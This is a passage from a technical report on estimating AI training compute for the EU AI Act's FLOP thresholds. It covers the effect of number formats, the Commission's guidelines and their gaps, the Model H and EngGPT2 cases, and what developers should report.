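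Other capacity figures start from 8-bit speeds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's 8-bit peak by the H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s. For most of NVIDIA's recent chips, an estimator can multiply the number of H100-equivalents by the H100's BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s to get roughly the right BF16 capacity, because their FP8 peaks, like the H100's, are twice their BF16 peaks. The same calculation would overstate the compute of a BF16 run on Rubin by a factor of 2.2, because one Rubin chip counts as 8.8 H100s by its preliminary FP8 peak but only 4.0 by its BF16 peak. An estimator who starts from H100-equivalents should first convert them back into a number of actual chips.

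## Reporting an estimate under compute rules

Developers know which number formats they used, so they can avoid most of the guesswork described in the previous section. In the EU, they also have a legal reason to get the total right. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

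The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later its AI Office, which supervises developers, sent the first formal requests for information. The office expected developers to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

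### The Commission's guidelines

An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers how to calculate training compute. Its main rules are:

- Developers may start from the hardware or from the model's architecture.
- They must count all operations equally, whatever the number format.
- They may leave out operations that the chips repeat to save memory.
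- The estimate should be, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure.
- They should document the method, the assumptions and the uncertainties.

The total counted toward the 10²⁵ threshold includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Generating data is inference, which may use a number format with fewer bits than training and usually keeps the chips less busy, so a hardware-based estimate needs a separate peak throughput and utilization for it. Developers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments and the training of a teacher model used in distillation.

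The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It promised to review them when practice or technology requires it. Its page for the document, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), offers only the original text of July 2025. The threshold may change sooner. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of it among the Commission's priorities for the year, but two months later Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update.

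### The missing number format

In its hardware formula, the European Commission defines H as the chips' "peak theoretical performance" but doesn't name a number format. The Commission uses 16-bit peaks in its two worked examples, 300 TFLOP/s for an A100 and 989 TFLOP/s for an H100, but doesn't explain why. A developer who used the H100 figure for an FP8 run, but measured utilization against the FP8 peak, would report half the true total.

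The rule to count all operations equally might add to the confusion, because readers could think it means the number format doesn't matter anywhere in the calculation.

For a cluster with several types of chip, the Commission tells developers to average the chips' peaks, weighted by the number of chips of each type. Averaging the peaks of different formats in a similar way can give a wrong estimate. Suppose a run on H100s spends half its time in BF16 at 40% of the BF16 peak and half in FP8 at 24% of the FP8 peak. Each chip averages 435 TFLOP/s over the run. Multiplying the average peak by the average utilization gives 475 TFLOP/s, which is 9% too high, because utilization was lower in the half with the higher peak. Multiplying the FP8 peak by the average utilization gives 633 TFLOP/s, which is 45% too high. The Commission lets developers calculate each period separately when the number of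 chips changes, and doing the same when the format changes gives the right answer.

The architecture method also has a flaw. The Commission gives the six-FLOP rule for "large" dense models, and a footnote defines a model as large if it has many more parameters than a twelfth of the tokens in its context. Even a model with a million parameters would meet this definition. Kaplan and colleagues, whose paper the Commission cites for the rule, compare the context with the model's width instead. The difference matters for long texts. In a standard model 4,096 numbers wide, trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens, attention would take about 2.7 times as much arithmetic as everything the six-FLOP rule counts.

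### Precision mismatches and the 30% margin

The 30% is a share of the reported figure, not the true one. If a developer reports R, the true total must be between 0.7R and 1.3R. A report can therefore be up to 43% above the true total but only 23% below it.

Confusing the H100's FP8 and BF16 peaks either doubles or halves the compute estimate, and both errors exceed the margin. As a percentage of the estimate itself, the error is 50% if the figure is doubled and 100% if it is halved. Multiplying a B300's FP4 peak by a utilization measured against BF16 gives an error of 83%.

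A developer that has measured its utilization can avoid these errors, but one planning its first FP8 run may have only the utilization from its last BF16 run. If FP8 makes training s times as fast, multiplying that utilization by the FP8 peak causes an error of (1 − s/2) times the reported figure, and multiplying it by the BF16 peak causes an error of (s − 1) times the reported figure.

| Realized speed-up (s) | Error with the FP8 peak | Error with the BF16 peak |
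|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 40% | 20% |
| 1.3 | 35% | 30% |
| 1.4 | 30% | 40% |
| 1.6 | 20% | 60% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 100% |

At a speed-up (s) of 1.2, which is typical of mixture-of-experts models, the BF16 peak meets the margin and the FP8 peak doesn't. At 1.4, the FP8 peak only just meets it, leaving no room for other errors. Between 1.3 and 1.4, both fail. For FP4 on a GB200, the FP4 peak is acceptable only if s is at least 2.8, and the BF16 peak only if s is at most 1.3. Hu measured values of 1.44 to 2.01, so neither peak would be acceptable. A short test run in the new format is better because it gives the achieved speed directly.

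Other mistakes are small enough to pass on their own. Using the H100's SXM peak for a PCIe board causes a 24% error, and counting a fully repeated forward pass causes a 25% error. Together they cause a 43% error.

An estimate can also be within the margin and still fall on the wrong side of a threshold. This can happen with any reported figure between 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer that budgeted 6 million H100-hours at 40% of the BF16 peak would expect to use 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and see no need to notify the Commission. If FP8 made the run 1.4 times as fast, the actual compute over those hours would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

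### Model H

The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. A model trained with more than that will usually count as general-purpose AI if it can generate language or turn text into images or video. To justify the threshold, the Commission estimated the compute of eight small models, which it didn't name. For one of them, Model H, it used the 370,000 hours on 80 GB H100s listed in the model's card. With a peak of 989 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50%, it arrived at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

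The model card for Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* lists the same number of hours on the same chip, so this is very probably Model H. The card also gives the number of parameters, 1.23 billion, and of training tokens, up to 9 trillion. The six-FLOP rule then gives

6 × (1.23 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) = 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

This estimate is a tenth of the Commission's figure and below the 10²³ FLOP threshold. If it is right, each GPU averaged 50 TFLOP/s, which is 5% of the BF16 peak rather than the 50% implied by the Commission's figure. The Commission's figure would then be too high by 90% of its reported value, three times the error it allows developers.

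The number format can't explain the gap, because using the FP8 peak would have made the Commission's estimate even higher. Attention adds far too little compute to explain it. Distillation probably doesn't explain it either. Meta trained the model partly on the outputs of two larger ones, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and the six-FLOP rule leaves out the forward passes that produced those outputs. But the model card lists 86,000 GPU-hours for producing them in a separate column, so the 370,000 hours probably don't include that work.

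The 3-billion-parameter model on the same model card needed 2.6 times as much arithmetic as the smaller model for the same number of tokens, but only 1.24 times as many GPU-hours. If the hours consist of a fixed part and a part that grows with the number of parameters, the fixed part is about 314,000 hours, and the remaining hours correspond to an ordinary utilization of 33%. Two models are thin evidence, but they suggest that most of the chip time went to something unrelated to model size, perhaps handling the data and the teachers' outputs.

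The teachers' forward passes during distillation may determine whether the model exceeds 10²³ FLOP. The annex excludes the compute for training a teacher but doesn't mention these passes. At 40% of the BF16 peak, 86,000 GPU-hours come to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP for the two models together.

The mark itself is still well supported. Model H has the highest of the eight estimates and would drop to the lowest, but the median would fall only from about 1.6 × 10²³ to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

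### Advice from the Joint Research Centre study

In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues address the missing number format by telling developers to use the peak throughput for the format they trained in. If the format changes during training, developers are to use a separate peak for each phase. The study gives the researchers' own views, not the Commission's.

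When two programs share a GPU, for example if one model trains in FP16 while another generates text in FP8, Erben and colleagues instead recommend the peak of the smallest format in use. Utilization measurements cover the whole GPU, so nobody can tell how much of the work belongs to each program. They accept that using this peak may overstate the total, because a cautious figure suits a rule meant to catch risky models.

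The overstatement can be large, though. Suppose the tensor cores of a B300 spend 90% of their busy time on BF16 training and 10% on FP4 inference. Applying the FP4 peak to all of that time gives a total four times the actual figure, an error of 75% of the reported figure. If the inference ran in FP8 instead, applying the FP8 peak would still give 1.8 times the actual figure. A developer who followed this advice could therefore exceed the Commission's margin. Overestimates could also strain regulators. Erben and colleagues themselves warn that the authorities could run short of staff if hundreds of models pass 10²⁵ FLOP. They expect frontier training to rarely share GPUs with other workloads, because the models need so much memory. When it does, developers can avoid the problem by calculating the training operations from parameters and tokens.

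One of their suggestions conflicts with the rule that all operations count equally. For BitNet, a design that stores each parameter in a single bit and replaces most multiplications with additions, they propose lowering the six in the six-FLOP rule to as little as 0.16. They get this by dividing six by 38, the factor by which BitNet reduces the energy used per operation. But compute rules count operations, not energy, and dropping every multiplication would at most halve the count, from six to three. A developer who used 0.16 would report about a twentieth of the additions the chips performed.

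Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, partly because it is simple and works for any training technique. To limit paperwork, they would accept averages for the whole cluster instead of logs from each GPU. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, so complete logs would be unwieldy. If a run changed number format, regulators would need a separate average for each format.

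In an annex, however, they recommend using both methods and reporting the harmonic mean, which for two estimates a and b is 2ab ÷ (a + b). This can hide a precision mismatch. If the count from parameters and tokens is correct and the hardware estimate is twice as high, the harmonic mean is 1.33 times the true total. The error is 25% of the reported figure, so the report would pass. If the hardware estimate is half the true total, the error is 50%. When the two methods differ by a factor of two, a developer should find the cause before combining them.

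### A published assessment

Few developers have published a calculation of this kind. The Italian company Engineering Group did so for its mixture-of-experts language model, which has 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026) report in *EngGPT2* the GPU-hours and utilization for each stage of training on A100s, and give the peak throughput as 312 TFLOP/s in FP16.

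| Stage | GPU-hours | Utilization | TFLOP/s per GPU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 235,000 | 21% | 65.5 | 5.5 × 10²² |
| Adaptation to long texts | 2,000 | 14% | 43.7 | 3.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Mid-training on selected data | 12,000 | 8% | 25 | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Post-training | 4,000 | Varied, below 10% | About 25, implied | 3.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Total | 253,000 | | | 5.7 × 10²² |

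Utilization in mid-training was less than half that in pretraining, so it matters to separate the stages. Applying the pretraining rate of 21% to all the hours would have overstated the total by about 5%. The error is small for this model, but it would be larger for a developer that spent more of its chip time on later stages.

The assessment doesn't include a cross-check, but the paper gives the numbers needed for one. With 3 billion active parameters and 2.5 trillion tokens, the six-FLOP rule gives 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, 21% below the reported total. The paper also gives the active share as 20.27% of the parameters, or about 3.2 billion, which narrows the difference to 15%. Attention probably accounts for some of the rest. The two methods therefore agree within the Commission's margin.

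The A100 has no FP8 peak, so this developer faced little risk of a precision mismatch. The estimate of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP is also so far below 10²⁵ that even a sixfold error wouldn't change the conclusion about systemic risk. Ciarfaglia and colleagues classify the model as general-purpose AI, although the estimate is below the Commission's indicative mark of 10²³ FLOP. The Commission allows a model below that mark to qualify if it is unusually versatile.

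### What to report

An estimate is easiest to check when the developer publishes the inputs along with the total. The table lists these inputs, with DeepSeek-V3's pretraining as an example.

| What to report | Mistake it prevents | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and board version | Using the peak of another board | H800, SXM board |
| GPU-hours for each stage | Comparing hours and tokens from different stages | 2.664 million for pretraining |
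| Number format of each type of operation | Treating a mixed run as all FP8 | FP8 for linear layers; BF16 or FP32 for attention and the output head |
| Utilization, and the peak it refers to | Pairing the percentage with another peak | 38.94% of 989 TFLOP/s, the dense BF16 peak |
| Achieved speed, and whether it includes repeated operations | Having to look up a peak at all | 385 TFLOP/s per GPU, without repeated operations |
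| Cross-check from parameters and tokens | Missing a factor of two | 250 billion FLOP per token × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
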